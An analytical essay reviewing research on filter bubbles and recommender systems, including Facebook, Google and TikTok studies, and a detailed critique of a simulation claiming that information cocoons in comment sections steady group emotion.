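Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limited exposure to opposing views more than algorithms did. Clicks had more than three times the effect of ranking for conservatives, but slightly less effect than ranking for liberals. In both groups, the largest drop in exposure came from who their friends were, so the conclusion holds for both only if a person's friends count as a choice. Many Facebook friendships come from school, family and work, and Facebook itself suggests people to add.

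Solomon Messing, one of the study's three authors, later acknowledged this problem in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), writing that the study's claim about individual choices ignored the possible influence of friend recommendations and, more broadly, the way a site's design steers its users. The study had other limits. It covered only people who volunteered their politics, it could not detect people who read a headline without clicking, and Facebook employed the authors and paid for the work.

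The figures are also more than ten years old, and Facebook has changed. Messing's essay discusses a larger 2023 study by Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues that made a similar comparison for the 2020 US election. It measured segregation on a scale from 0, where liberals and conservatives see the same things, to 1, where they see nothing in common. Segregation rose after ranking when the researchers counted by website, but on average it did not change when they counted by individual story. In the story count, ranking slightly increased segregation among links that users and pages shared, and reduced it among links shared in Facebook groups.

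Messing prefers counting by story because counting by website groups all YouTube links together, whether they lead to a socialist or a nationalist. Messing has a stake in this, as a former Facebook employee with an earlier finding to defend, but the argument is sound.

Liberals and conservatives also look far more segregated overall when studies count individual stories. This is a problem for the claim that most people's information is mixed, because many of the studies cited for it score whole websites. If a liberal reads only Nicholas Kristof's columns in the New York Times and a conservative reads only Bret Stephens's, such a study records them as sharing a source.

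### What people could have read and what they chose

*Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption* (Flaxman, Goel and Rao, 2016), the best-known study of web browsing, has this weakness. It used three months of browsing records from 2013 for 50,000 Americans who regularly read news online, collected through the Bing Toolbar, an add-on for Internet Explorer. Flaxman and colleagues scored each news site by the estimated share of its readers who had voted Republican. The BBC scored 0.30 and Newsmax 0.61. They measured segregation as the expected gap between the scores of sites that two randomly chosen people visited.

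Segregation was higher for articles that people reached through social networks and search engines than for those they reached directly, especially for opinion pieces. Yet social networks and search engines also brought people more articles from the side they liked less.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose one person visits only CNN (0.42) and another visits only Fox News (0.59). The gap between them is 0.17, and neither sees anything from the other side. On social media, the first reads nine Huffington Post articles (0.35) for every one from Fox, while the second reads nine from Newsmax for every one from the New York Times (0.31). Their averages are now 0.37 and 0.58, so the gap has widened to 0.21 even though each gets a tenth of their news from the other side.

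Both effects were modest, since 75 per cent of the traffic was to ordinary reporting that people reached by going directly to a news site. Only about one in 300 clicks leading out of Facebook went to substantive news. But among people who went directly to news sites, those who mostly visited left-leaning ones very rarely read conservative ones, and vice versa. So the study is better evidence that choice narrows people's news than that most people's news is mixed. It covers desktop browsing in 2013, when social media played a smaller part in how people got news.

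Browsing records show what people opened, but not what else was on the screen. For *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), Robertson, Green and colleagues collected both. Volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the Google results they saw. The researchers compared these with the results the volunteers followed and all the news sites they visited. The final version, published in Nature in 2023, covered 275 people in 2018 and 418 in 2020, according to Northeastern University.

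Each news site had a score between −1, if only Democrats in a large sample of Twitter users shared it, and 1, if only Republicans did. The preprint reports the following gaps between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat:

| Type of news | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Results that Google showed | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Results that people followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
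| All news sites that people visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Differences in age, other personal characteristics and search terms largely explained the small gap in what Google showed. People then widened the gap by choosing among those results, which is hard to blame on Google. Republicans did most of the widening. After allowing for search terms, Robertson and colleagues found that strong Republicans followed more right-leaning sources than independents did, while strong Democrats did not differ significantly from independents. In each year, about 12 per cent of participants accounted for 90 per cent of visits to unreliable news.

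The gap for all news sites is weaker evidence of free choice, because people reach some of those sites through Facebook, Twitter and other ranked feeds. Google Search users have to type in what they want, whereas a video app can start playing clips without a request, so Google's similar results for both parties don't show that TikTok's would be similar.

*Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) also found that news sites drew a more politically varied audience through Google Search than through other routes. This describes each site's audience, however, and each visitor could still have read only one side.

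### When past choices train the algorithm

Critics can object to all these comparisons that choices and algorithms are not separate causes. Bakshy and colleagues list a user's past clicks among the factors that determined the order of the feed. If Facebook ranked a conservative story low for a liberal user, it may have done so because she had ignored similar stories before, which would make her partly responsible for the 8 per cent. But her clicks also depended on what earlier rankings had shown her. A study that assigns one step of this feedback loop to the user and the next to the software is dividing it according to what data are available.

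Dahlgren replies that the feedback loop is weak, because an algorithm can observe what people choose but not what they prefer. An atheist may visit a religious website to find arguments to rebut. Someone may pick a film about journalism because of its actors, and people "like" posts partly to make an impression on their friends. Many recommenders also learn from groups of similar users, so they bring other people's tastes into a feed. Dahlgren concludes that filter bubbles are very unlikely even as a purely technical matter.

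That conclusion is too strong, because clicks can be a poor guide to preferences and still push a feed in one direction. In the earlier example, Ana only mildly preferred agreeable posts, yet her feed became almost entirely one-sided. The similar users whose tastes influence her feed may also be as partisan as she is.

A better reply is that researchers can measure what the loop produces. Robertson and colleagues found that Google showed strong Republicans and strong Democrats nearly the same results, which would be unlikely if years of partisan clicking had taught it to give each side its own news. On Facebook in 2020, ranking left the average segregation between liberals and conservatives unchanged when researchers measured it by story. However one divides the responsibility, the ranking loop added little political narrowing in these two cases. This evidence does not cover the friends,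 pages and groups that Facebook suggested to people, or the narrowing of topics, which Piao and colleagues measured.

### Polarisation without a bubble

Narrower feeds don't necessarily polarise people. Dahlgren accepts that personalisation gives people different information, but considers this trivial. The more interesting claim, that personalisation polarises society, is unproven. In Dahlgren's view, people who believe in filter bubbles tend to make the second claim, then defend only the first when challenged.

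Two findings about whole societies count against the second claim. In the United States, polarisation rose most between 1996 and 2016 among the groups least likely to use the internet. In a comparison of nine wealthy countries over four decades, polarisation rose in four, most of all in the United States, and fell in the other five. Dahlgren suggests that the United States is an outlier, with its two-party system, weak public broadcasting and steep decline in trust in the press. Both findings make it unlikely that the internet is the main cause of polarisation, but it could still have a smaller effect, since they do not show how polarised internet users would have been without it.

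Bruns thinks the filter that matters is "in our heads". Strong partisans do read mainstream news, but often to add to their picture of the enemy. A conspiracy theorist may take a fact check as further proof of the conspiracy if the supposed conspirators published it. People who read like this would gain little from a more varied feed. The experiments that altered Facebook feeds around the 2020 election also found no change in political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* Bruns still wants regulators to make platforms remove extremist accounts, limit disinformation and open themselves to independent researchers.

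Sadiq and Shukla (2026) also treat exposure and attitudes as separate questions in their September 2026 review, *Consensus or conflict?*. They searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for work published from 2020 to 2025, combining terms for recommender systems with "filter bubble", "echo chamber" or "selective exposure". They found 375 records, including 146 duplicates. After reading the abstracts and then the full texts, they kept 60 studies, including 23 experiments, 14 models or simulations and three platform audits.

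Sadiq and Shukla found extensive and fairly direct evidence that recommenders affect which topics, sources and viewpoints users can easily see. The evidence that recommenders change attitudes was less direct and less consistent. Simulations tended to show more potential for polarisation, while experiments with real users usually found effects that depended on the circumstances. Only 14 of the 60 studies reviewed traced a complete feedback loop, in which a user's response to one set of recommendations affected a later set, and some of those used a computer model. The review therefore supports Bruns and Dahlgren's doubts about polarisation, but it doesn't support the idea that recommenders leave exposure unchanged.

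Sadiq and Shukla graded the studies by awarding up to two points on each of six criteria, such as the research design and whether the evidence supported the conclusions. They rated 38 studies as higher quality, 20 as moderate and two as lower. They devised this scale themselves, and nobody had validated it. The grades did not affect which studies they included or how much weight each one received. One author did the first round of screening, coding and grading, and the other checked it, so there were no independent second ratings. The studies were too different to combine statistically, so Sadiq and Shukla could not estimate the size of any effect.

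The search terms are a more serious limitation, because "polarisation" was not one of the main ones. Sadiq and Shukla ran a second search for it and checked the further studies they found for new mechanisms, but did not add them to the 60. Their reference list omits the Facebook feed experiments from the 2020 election and the Google study by Robertson and colleagues. The review may therefore make the evidence on attitudes look thinner than it is.

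## The case that more accurate recommendation steadies group emotion

Ren and colleagues agree with critics of personalised feeds that recommenders help to build information cocoons, but argue that cocoons can make groups emotionally steadier. Most critics, and most of the researchers who doubt them, assume that narrowing people's information would be bad, though the two sides disagree about what narrows it. In Ren and colleagues' simulation of 3,000 users, the group's average emotion moved about a third as far when readers saw the 15 per cent of comments closest to their own views as when they saw every comment.

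*IC always bad?*, the early version by Ren, Fan and colleagues (August 2024), makes the boldest claims, including that cocoons can act as a protective "harbor" when opinions compete online. In their April 2025 revision, the researchers write more cautiously that cocoons may stabilise group emotion "under specific conditions".

### Why a cocoon might do some good

The argument starts from the premise that every platform has to select posts, because the supply is almost endless while people have limited time and small screens. Most platforms are businesses, and they select for what users like and keep coming back to, rather than for quality or completeness. Ren and colleagues think heavy users have tacitly accepted this, and that eliminating cocoons is largely impractical. They also complain that earlier research looked only at the harm cocoons do.

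The early version lists several benefits of cocoons. They give people comfortable, safe surroundings and meet their need for belonging and self-esteem. They make people more loyal to their group and help members work together. They also spare people some conflict over opinions and values, which reduces their "social dissatisfaction and willingness to resist".

These benefits do not all lead to calm. Group members who feel loyal to one another may also find it easier to protest. Yuan and Wang cite an analysis of opposition to a nuclear project in the Chinese city of Lianyungang, which found that a cocoon strengthened residents' group identity, polarised them and contributed to collective action. Whether it is good for people to be less willing to resist depends on what they would have resisted. Yuan and Wang also mention a scholar who thinks cocoons can help a society reach consensus, but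 they judge that most researchers expect more harm than good.

There is better evidence that people want what cocoons are supposed to give them. Wu, Zou and Zou (2026), in *The psychological motivation of users actively constructing information cocoons*, surveyed 807 Chinese undergraduates. The students rated statements about their habits, such as cutting down on content that contradicted their views, and about six possible motives. On five-point scales, students who scored one point higher on wanting to belong scored 0.62 points higher on cocooning. The difference was also 0.62 points for wanting control and security, but only 0.32 for wanting to avoid failure and negative emotions.

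When Wu and colleagues put four of the motives into one statistical model, the figure for avoiding failure and negative emotions became slightly negative, at −0.15. Students who scored high on one motive tended to score high on the others, which may explain the reversal. Still, the survey supports belonging as a motive better than it supports escape from bad feelings. It also relied on students who already understood the term "information cocoon", and it asked them why they built cocoons, not whether the cocoons made them calmer.

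### The cocoon in the comment section

Most research on cocoons deals with which posts a platform shows, but Ren and colleagues focused on the comments underneath. If a platform also personalises the comments, two people can open the same post and read different reactions to it. Each may then conclude that "their views are supported and resonated by the majority". Readers are less likely to notice this kind of filtering because the post is the same for everyone. The researchers call the result a hidden comment area cocoon.

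Critics of personalised feeds could accept all of this and draw the opposite conclusion. In Sunstein's account of social comparison, people who learn that others share their view often take a bolder position. Ren and colleagues expect people to be reassured instead. The two sides therefore disagree more about how people react when they seem to be in the majority than about what the software does.

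Chinese users have noticed such differences. In 2023 a man from Shaanxi Province watched a Douyin video of a couple arguing, then opened it on his girlfriend's phone, according to Shine's *Douyin's gender-tailored comments sections spark controversy*. The top comments he saw were all by men on his phone and all by women on hers. The technology outlet Chapingjun then had one male and two female employees compare comments on several videos. They saw much the same comments under videos by a beauty vlogger and a male health presenter, but different ones under a lawyer's video about dowries. Chapingjun could not tell whether an algorithm was responsible.

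Yan and Wu (2026) tested this more carefully in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*. They created 25 TikTok accounts and trained 20 of them for three days by searching for well-known partisan channels, such as MSNBC or Fox News, and watching their videos. The other five accounts had no history. Of the trained accounts, they kept the nine left-leaning and eight right-leaning ones whose recommended videos matched their training. They then used all 22 remaining accounts to open the comments on 65 videos about the 2024 US presidential election. The videos came from politically neutral channels and had plenty of comments from both sides.

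The accounts saw almost the same comments, with any two lists sharing on average more than 92 per cent of their combined comments. But the order differed strongly on a quarter of the videos, especially between accounts with opposite politics when one side dominated the discussion. Yan and Wu looked more closely at five videos and found preliminary signs that, on some of them, TikTok moved comments up when they matched an account's politics.

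Changing the order of comments can matter a good deal, since TikTok's website shows only five or six on a screen and offers no other way to sort them. Readers who stop after the first screen may be in something close to a hidden cocoon, because they have to keep scrolling to see comments from the other side. The effect could also be larger for real users, whose histories are much longer than three days.

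Facebook also ranks comments for each user. Meta's *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system*, updated in April 2026, explains that the system uses both the user's recent activity and a comment's popularity with all viewers. The system predicts whether the user will like the comment, whether it will bring meaningful replies and whether it is abusive. Meta does not list agreement with the user's opinions among the main predictions, although predicting likes could favour it indirectly. Users can also switch to the newest comments or to all comments.

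According to the early version of the paper, hidden comment cocoons are widespread in real social networks. The evidence from TikTok and Facebook supports a weaker claim, that some platforms personalise the order of comments, sometimes favouring those a reader agrees with.

### The simulated network

Ren and colleagues built a network of 3,000 users and gave each user three numbers. The viewpoint, p, runs from 0 to 1 and represents the user's position on a post's topic. The emotion, m, runs from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The third number, f, which the researchers call "faith", represents how much a poster's beliefs influence whether others comment.

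Viewpoints and faith follow a bell curve around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so most users are moderates. Emotions follow a bell curve around 0. The formulas don't link emotion to viewpoint, so a user with an extreme viewpoint is no more likely than a moderate to start out angry.

Users have five ties each on average, but the network is scale-free, which means that a few hubs have a great many ties and most users have only a few, much as on platforms where celebrities have millions of followers.

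A post begins with 0.6 per cent of the users, or 18 people. At each time step, everyone who has posted it has some chance of passing it to each neighbour, who then posts it too. The researchers borrowed this process from a simple model of infectious disease in which nobody recovers. They reason that people may forget some of what they read, but the original post and its influence remain.

A user who receives a post may also comment on it. If user i receives a post from user j, the probability of a comment is

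θ = θ₀ × [fⱼ + (1 − 2|pᵢ − pⱼ|)²] / 2

The constant θ₀ = 0.00862 keeps comments rare. The term with fⱼ makes people more likely to comment on posters with a lot of faith. The squared term is 1 when the two users' viewpoints match, falls to 0 when they are 0.5 apart, and returns to 1 when they are at opposite ends of the scale, so people comment most when they strongly agree or strongly disagree. If the poster's faith is 0.5, a reader with the same viewpoint has a 0.65 per cent chance of commenting, three times the chance of a reader whose viewpoint is 0.5 away.

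The network also changes as the post spreads, and at each step every tie has a 10 per cent chance of being replaced. To find a new contact for a user, the program ranks everyone by how close their viewpoint is to that user's, keeps the closest share (1 − RA), and picks one of them at random. At an RA of 0, the new contact could be anyone. At 50 per cent it comes from the nearest 1,500 users, and at 85 per cent from the nearest 450. Over time, a high RA surrounds users with people who hold similar viewpoints.

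RA controls the comments in the same way. When a user is about to receive a post, the program ranks everyone who has commented on the poster by how close their viewpoints are to the user's. The user sees only the closest share, again 1 − RA. Out of 20 comments, a user would see all 20 at an RA of 0, ten at 50 per cent and three at 85 per cent.

RA therefore controls both the filter on whom people know and the filter on what they read. Ren and colleagues treat it as the average accuracy of a platform's recommendation algorithms.

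### How a reader's emotion changes

A reader's emotion responds to the poster and to the visible comments. The change is

Δmᵣ = (1/l) × Σ [(mᵢ + mₖ)/2 − mᵣ]

and the program adds it to the reader's current emotion:

new mᵣ = old mᵣ + Δmᵣ

Here mᵣ is the reader's emotion, mᵢ is the poster's, mₖ is that of the person who wrote comment k, and l is the number of comments. For each comment, the program finds the midpoint between the poster's emotion and the commenter's, then measures its distance from the reader's emotion. The reader's emotion moves by the average of these distances.

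The formula is simpler than it looks. The average distance includes a full −mᵣ, which cancels the reader's old emotion when the program adds the two together. What remains is

new mᵣ = ½ × (poster's emotion) + ½ × (average emotion of the commenters)

Suppose someone posts angrily about a new housing estate, with an emotion of −0.8. The reader has a viewpoint of 0.72 and is in a fairly good mood, at 0.2. Four people have commented:

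| Commenter | Viewpoint | Distance from the reader | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Emil | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Farid | 0.40 | 0.32 | −0.6 |
| Greta | 0.10 | 0.62 | −0.8 |

At an RA of 0 the reader sees all four comments, whose average emotion is −0.2. The reader's emotion becomes half of −0.8 plus half of −0.2, which is −0.5. At an RA of 50 per cent the reader sees only Dora and Emil, whose average is 0.3, and ends up at −0.25. The angry post still lowers the reader's mood, but by 0.45 points instead of 0.7.

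This happens only because the people who agree with the reader are also the cheerful ones. If Dora and Emil swapped emotions with Greta and Farid, the average at 50 per cent would be −0.7, and the reader would end up at −0.75, which is worse than if they saw everything. The program selects comments by viewpoint, regardless of their emotion, so Ren and colleagues could not tell from the formula alone whether a higher RA calms people and had to run the simulation.

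### What happened as RA rose

With RA at 85 per cent, the post spread quickly, and the share of users who had posted rose from almost nothing to about 90 per cent over the first 100 time steps. The group's average emotion also changed most then. The researchers concluded that fast spread and unstable emotion go together, and compared this with controversial news that leaves people overloaded, confused or distressed.

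They then repeated the simulation at other settings of RA, always starting from the same network and the same average emotion, −0.016. The range in the last column is the gap between the highest and lowest averages that the group reached:

| RA | Share of comments visible | Lowest average | Highest average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | −0.027 | 0.056 | 0.083 |
| 20% | 80% | −0.050 | 0.000 | 0.050 |
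| 50% | 50% | −0.048 | −0.007 | 0.041 |
| 85% | 15% | −0.016 | 0.011 | 0.027 |
| Close to 100% | Almost none | −0.016 | −0.016 | 0.000 |

The range shrinks with every increase in RA. At 85 per cent it is about a third of its size at 0, and as RA approaches 100 per cent the average does not move. Ren and colleagues read this as evidence that people's emotions are less volatile when recommendations match their preferences more precisely, and expect "a more harmonious public discourse environment" as a result.

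The pattern concerns how far the group's mood moved, and a higher RA did not steadily make the group happier or unhappier. With no filtering, the group mostly became more cheerful. At 20 and 50 per cent it mostly became gloomier, and at 85 per cent its mood never fell below its starting point. All the movements were small, and the largest covered about 4 per cent of a scale from −1 to 1.

The researchers also plotted the emotions of individual users, which matter more for polarisation than the average. At an RA of 85 per cent, the users who received the most comments were mainly neutral. At 20 per cent, their emotions were much more varied and fewer were neutral. Ren and colleagues conclude that accurate recommendation encourages "neutral emotional conformity" among influential people but makes information less varied.

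Such users could do a lot to calm everyone else. A poster supplies half of each reader's new emotion, so a neutral poster with many followers moves many people towards neutral. This is the paper's most relevant evidence for the claim that accurate recommendation reduces polarisation, but it consists only of plots at two settings, with no measure of how much the emotions converged, such as the standard deviation.

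### Comparisons with Weibo and Math Overflow

The researchers compared the model with the spread of three real stories on Sina Weibo. A story about a celebrity whose vehicle hit a camel lasted about 14 hours. The other two, about well-known doctors at a Shanghai hospital and copyright disputes on a platform, each lasted about a month. After the researchers put all the data on the same scale and aligned them in time, the simulated curve closely matched the real ones, which also rose fast and then levelled off.

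Ren and colleagues also compared the simulated comments with records from Math Overflow, a website where mathematicians ask and answer questions. After they removed the many simulated users who neither wrote nor received comments, the two networks had similar average numbers of links and similar proportions of users with few and many links. The networks differed somewhat among users with 10 to 30 links, which the researchers attributed to the simulated network being young while Math Overflow had had years to develop.

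Further runs varied the size of the network, the average number of ties and the number of people who had the post at the start. The post spread in much the same way each time. It spread more slowly in a "small-world" network, which has fewer influential hubs, but the curve had a similar shape.

These checks give some reason to trust the model's simulation of how posts spread and who comments on them. None of the checks measured emotions, so the link between RA and calm is supported only by the simulation.

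### Managing cocoons

Ren and colleagues advise platforms to manage the structure and influence of cocoons instead of trying to abolish them. They don't recommend a particular RA setting, and they acknowledge that higher RA leaves people with less varied information. A platform that took their advice would have to decide how much variety to give up for steadier group emotion.

In the simulation, raising RA from 0 to 20 per cent hid only the most distant fifth of the comments, yet it reduced the range of the group's average emotion by about 40 per cent. Raising it from 20 to 85 per cent hid another 65 per cent of the comments but took off only a further 28 per cent of the original range. If real groups behaved the same way, a platform could get much of the calm from a mild filter and leave most disagreement visible. That would depend on whether the simulated calm comes from something that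 also happens in real people.

During Chinese regulators' campaign against information cocoons, Weibo, WeChat, Kuaishou and Bilibili changed their features to offer more varied content, more choice and more transparent algorithms, according to Yicai Global's *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down*. If more varied content works like a lower RA, Ren and colleagues' model predicts that the average mood on these platforms should have become less stable. Researchers with access to posts from before and after the changes could test this prediction.

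Under this model, regulators also have a reason to look at comments separately from posts. A platform could recommend a balanced set of posts and still show each user only the friendliest comments on them. Regulators who measured only the variety of posts would miss this. A platform could also widen the range of posts but leave comments personalised, to keep some of the supposed comfort of a cocoon.

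### Agreement within groups and distance between them

Another defence of cocoons comes from research on online shopping. Sihua Chen, Han Qiu and Wei He studied shoppers in *The information cocoon paradox* (2025) because most earlier work had dealt with politics and social media, where they thought direct evidence was lacking. They combined several research methods with a simulation to examine how cocoons form among shoppers and affect what groups of shoppers think.

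Chen, Qiu and He found that AI-driven recommendations strengthen the link between a shopper's own preferences and whether a cocoon forms. Algorithms therefore matter, but their effect depends on the shopper's tastes. A shopper who likes only one style of clothing might look at a narrow range of clothes in an ordinary shop, and a recommender would help her narrow it further.

They found that cocoons brought shoppers in the same group closer together and moved different groups apart. In Ren and colleagues' simulation, the users who received many comments, whose emotions were mainly neutral, converged similarly. The simulation could not show groups moving apart because it treated all 3,000 users as a single group.

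Treating people as a single group can hide a lot. Suppose six shoppers rate a brand of trainers from 0 to 10. Three like sportswear and give it 4, 6 and 8. The other three prefer formal shoes and give it 2, 4 and 6. After some months in their cocoons, the sportswear fans all give it 7 and the others all give it 3.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the sportswear fans | 6 | 7 |
| Average of the others | 4 | 3 |
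| Gap between the groups | 2 | 4 |
| Average of all six | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation of all six | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The members of each group now agree completely and the gap between the groups has doubled, but the overall average has not changed and the overall spread has barely moved. Someone who looked only at the last two rows would conclude that the cocoons had almost no effect. If emotions behaved like these ratings, a platform could look steady by Ren and colleagues' main measure while its users sorted themselves into groups with increasingly different moods.

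Chen, Qiu and He want online shops to make full use of cocoons while policymakers encourage a more inclusive and diverse society. The two aims are easier to combine in shopping than in politics. Agreement among people with similar tastes can help a shopper, because their reviews are a good guide to what she will like, and she isn't harmed if another group prefers different shoes. But voters who disagree about immigration have to live under the same law, and a wider gap between their groups makes it harder to agree on one.

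## Why the group stays calm in the simulation

In Ren and colleagues' simulation, a post changes a reader's emotion only if the reader can see at least one comment under it. RA hides comments, so a high setting can calm a group simply by preventing posts from affecting readers' emotions. That would happen even if like-minded people had no calming influence on one another. The calculations below, which are not in the paper, apply its formulas to small cases to separate the effect of hiding comments from the effect of choosing similar ones.

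### Posts with no visible comments

Suppose Hana is in a slightly bad mood, at −0.2, and opens a cheerful post by someone whose emotion is 0.6. Ten people have commented, and their average emotion is 0.1. In the model, Hana's new emotion is half the poster's emotion plus half the average emotion of the commenters she can see.

At an RA of 0 she sees all ten comments and moves to 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35. At 80 per cent she sees only comments from the two people whose viewpoints are closest to hers. If their average emotion is −0.1, she moves to 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25. As RA approaches 100 per cent, no comments remain for the formula to add up, so she stays at −0.2.

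Hiding eight of the ten comments therefore reduces the change in Hana's mood only from 0.55 to 0.45, but hiding the last two as well reduces it to zero. The formula includes the poster's emotion only in combination with a commenter's, so the poster has full influence if at least one comment is visible and none otherwise. Even the most joyful or furious post on the network would not change Hana's mood if nobody had commented on it.

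This explains the paper's most striking result, that the group's average emotion did not change as RA approached 100 per cent. When every comment is hidden, no user's emotion can change. The result would have been the same if the program had hidden comments at random or hidden the friendliest ones first.

Comments can also run out at much lower settings. If a post has five comments, an RA of 85 per cent leaves 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 of a comment. Ren and colleagues do not explain how their program rounds such numbers. If it rounds down, a post needs the following number of comments before a reader sees any:

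| RA | Comments needed for one to be visible |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 20% | 2 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 85% | 7 |
| 99% | 100 |

If the program rounds to the nearest whole number instead, a post needs four comments at 85 per cent for one to stay visible. It probably does not round up, because one comment would then stay visible at any setting below 100 per cent, and the average would have moved.

Few simulated users are likely to receive seven comments early on. A poster with average faith has at most a 0.65 per cent chance of getting a comment each time a post reaches someone. Even if a post reached all five of an ordinary user's contacts at each of the first 100 time steps, and all five shared the user's viewpoint, the user could expect only about three comments. Hubs would get more because they have many contacts. So at 85 per cent, most ordinary users' posts may have had no effect on anyone's emotions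 during the period when the group's mood usually changed most.

Without knowing how many comments each post had, nobody can tell how much of the extra steadiness at 85 per cent came from missing comments and how much from similar commenters.

### A steady average with a wide spread

Suppose two other people, Ivo and Jun, open the same post at the same time as Hana. Ivo is cheerful, at 0.7, and Jun is unhappy, at −0.5. The two commenters closest to Ivo's viewpoint have an average emotion of −0.2, and the two closest to Jun's average 0.1.

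| | Before reading | RA 0% | RA 80% | RA close to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | −0.2 | 0.35 | 0.25 | −0.2 |
| Ivo | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.7 |
| Jun | −0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | −0.5 |
| Average | 0 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.51 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.51 |

The paper's main measure of stability is how far the group's average emotion moves. By that measure, the group is most stable when RA is close to 100 per cent, but its members remain as far apart as they were at the start. When they see every comment, the average moves most and their differences disappear. Each reader's old emotion drops out of the formula, so everyone who sees the same post and comments ends up feeling exactly the same.

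The same thing can be worked out for any number of comments. Suppose that the emotions of the poster and the commenters are independent of one another, and that each has a variance of s² (the variance is the square of the standard deviation). Half the poster's emotion contributes s²/4 to the variance of the reader's new emotion. The average emotion of n commenters has a variance of s²/n, and half of that average contributes s²/(4n). Together they give

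variance after one update = s²(1 + 1/n)/4

For a post with 20 comments, this gives:

| RA | Visible comments | Variance after one update | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 0.26 s² | 0.51 s |
| 50% | 10 | 0.28 s² | 0.52 s |
| 85% | 3 | 0.33 s² | 0.58 s |
| Close to 100% | 0 | s² | s |

Seeing more comments should therefore bring people's emotions closer together, although most of the effect comes from seeing any comments at all. This also fits *How Do Emotions Spread And Affect Decision-Making In Social Networks?* (2026), which describes emotional contagion as a process in which people "converge emotionally".

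Ren and colleagues' plots of individual users show the opposite. The users with the most comments were closer to neutral at an RA of 85 per cent than at 20 per cent. Missing comments cannot easily explain this, because people would then keep their starting emotions, which were not mostly neutral.

The variance formula covers only one update. As the simulation continues, users influence one another and their emotions stop being independent. A high RA also surrounds people with contacts who share their viewpoint, which may make the most influential users more neutral over many updates. The result could also be due to chance, since each plot shows one network and a scale-free network has only a few large hubs. Comparing the standard deviation of all 3,000 users' emotions before and after the post spread would show whether the whole group converged.

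### How large the movements are

When everyone saw every comment, the group's average emotion moved by at most about 4 per cent of the scale, so by this measure the group was fairly calm.

Chance alone can produce differences about as large as some of those between settings. The starting emotions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 before the limits at −1 and 1 apply. If the program redraws values outside those limits, the standard deviation falls to about 0.54, and the average of 3,000 users has a sampling error of 0.54/√3000, or about 0.01. The ranges at 20 and 50 per cent, 0.050 and 0.041, differ by roughly the same amount. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because every setting of RA began with the same average.

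Events during a run may add more chance variation. The post starts with 18 randomly chosen users, whose average emotion will typically differ from the population's by 0.54/√18, or about 0.13, which is more than any range in the results. If those 18 users or a few hubs happen to be cheerful, they could pull the whole group upwards. This might explain why the average mostly rose at some settings and mostly fell at others.

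Ren and colleagues do not report how many times they ran each setting or how much the results varied between runs. Among other simulation studies of recommenders, *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics* (2025) reports 50 simulations at each setting, with 95 per cent confidence intervals, and *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) reports ten runs of each recommender with everything else kept the same.

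Still, chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. If RA had no effect, the four ranges at settings from 0 to 85 per cent would be equally likely to come out in any of 24 orders. Only one of those orders falls at every step, so the probability of getting it by luck is about 4 per cent. RA probably did make the average steadier in this simulation, but the same would happen if a higher RA simply left more posts without visible comments.

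### What the real-world comparisons tested

The comparisons with Weibo and Math Overflow cannot support the emotional part of the model, even indirectly, because emotion does not affect how simulated posts spread or who comments on them. The chance of passing on a post depends on the poster's faith and number of ties, and the chance of a comment depends on faith and viewpoints. Reversing the emotion formula, so that cheerful posts made readers miserable, would not have changed how well the simulated posts matched the Weibo stories.

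For the same reason, furious posts in the simulation spread no faster than dull ones. Yet Ren and colleagues cite research by Stieglitz and Dang-Xuan that found emotionally charged messages spread faster and further than neutral ones. If real platforms work that way, the emotions that reach most people are not a random sample of what users feel, and the model leaves out one of the main ways a feed could become heated.

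It is also hard to check exactly what the program did, because the paper provides no link to the code. According to the text, RA filters the comments, but the printed algorithm for updating emotions includes every link that points to the poster and leaves out RA. The printed algorithm is probably incomplete. If the program had followed it, RA could have affected emotions only by changing people's contacts. Readers would then still have seen comments as RA approached 100 per cent, and the average would have moved.

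### Is RA a measure of accuracy?

Ren and colleagues treat RA as the accuracy of a platform's algorithms, but even in their simulation, a more accurate recommender would not behave like RA. In their formula for comments, people are most likely to comment when they strongly agree or strongly disagree. For example, a reader with a viewpoint of 0.1 has a 0.23 per cent chance of commenting on a post by a moderate at 0.5 and a 0.37 per cent chance of commenting on one by an opponent at 0.9, if both posters have average faith.

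A recommender that accurately predicted comments would therefore rank the opponent above the moderate. RA does the reverse, because it ranks people only by how close their viewpoints are to the user's. It would predict comments accurately if users responded only to people who agreed with them, but in the model they also respond to people who disagree.

Real comment systems also predict responses rather than agreement. *Comment Staytime Prediction with LLM-enhanced Comment Understanding* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, built by engineers at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, that predicts how long each user will stay in a video's comment section. In training, the system also learns to predict which comments that user will like or reply to. The engineers released records of these likes and replies from 34,701 users, collected in October 2023. Their work supports the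 idea that platforms study individual users' tastes in comments. It gives no reason to think better predictions would fill the comment section with people who agree with the user, since someone may reply to a comment because it annoys them.

RA also removes far more comments than researchers have seen real platforms remove. In *You See It, They Don't*, Nutakki, Kempermann and Weber (2026) set up four Instagram accounts that differed in gender and political leaning, and used each from two locations to open the same 200 posts. On average, only 12 per cent of the top ten comments differed between two sets of results, and the differences were smaller on news posts. The order of the comments varied much more. Yan and Wu found a similar pattern on TikTok, where partisan accounts saw nearly the same comments but sometimes in a different order.

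The Instagram accounts were new, so the platform knew little about them, and long-standing users might see larger differences. Reordering can also hide comments from people who read only the first few, but a phone screen holds about the same number of comments however well the platform ranks them. A more accurate real recommender changes which comments people see first, whereas RA also reduces how many they see.

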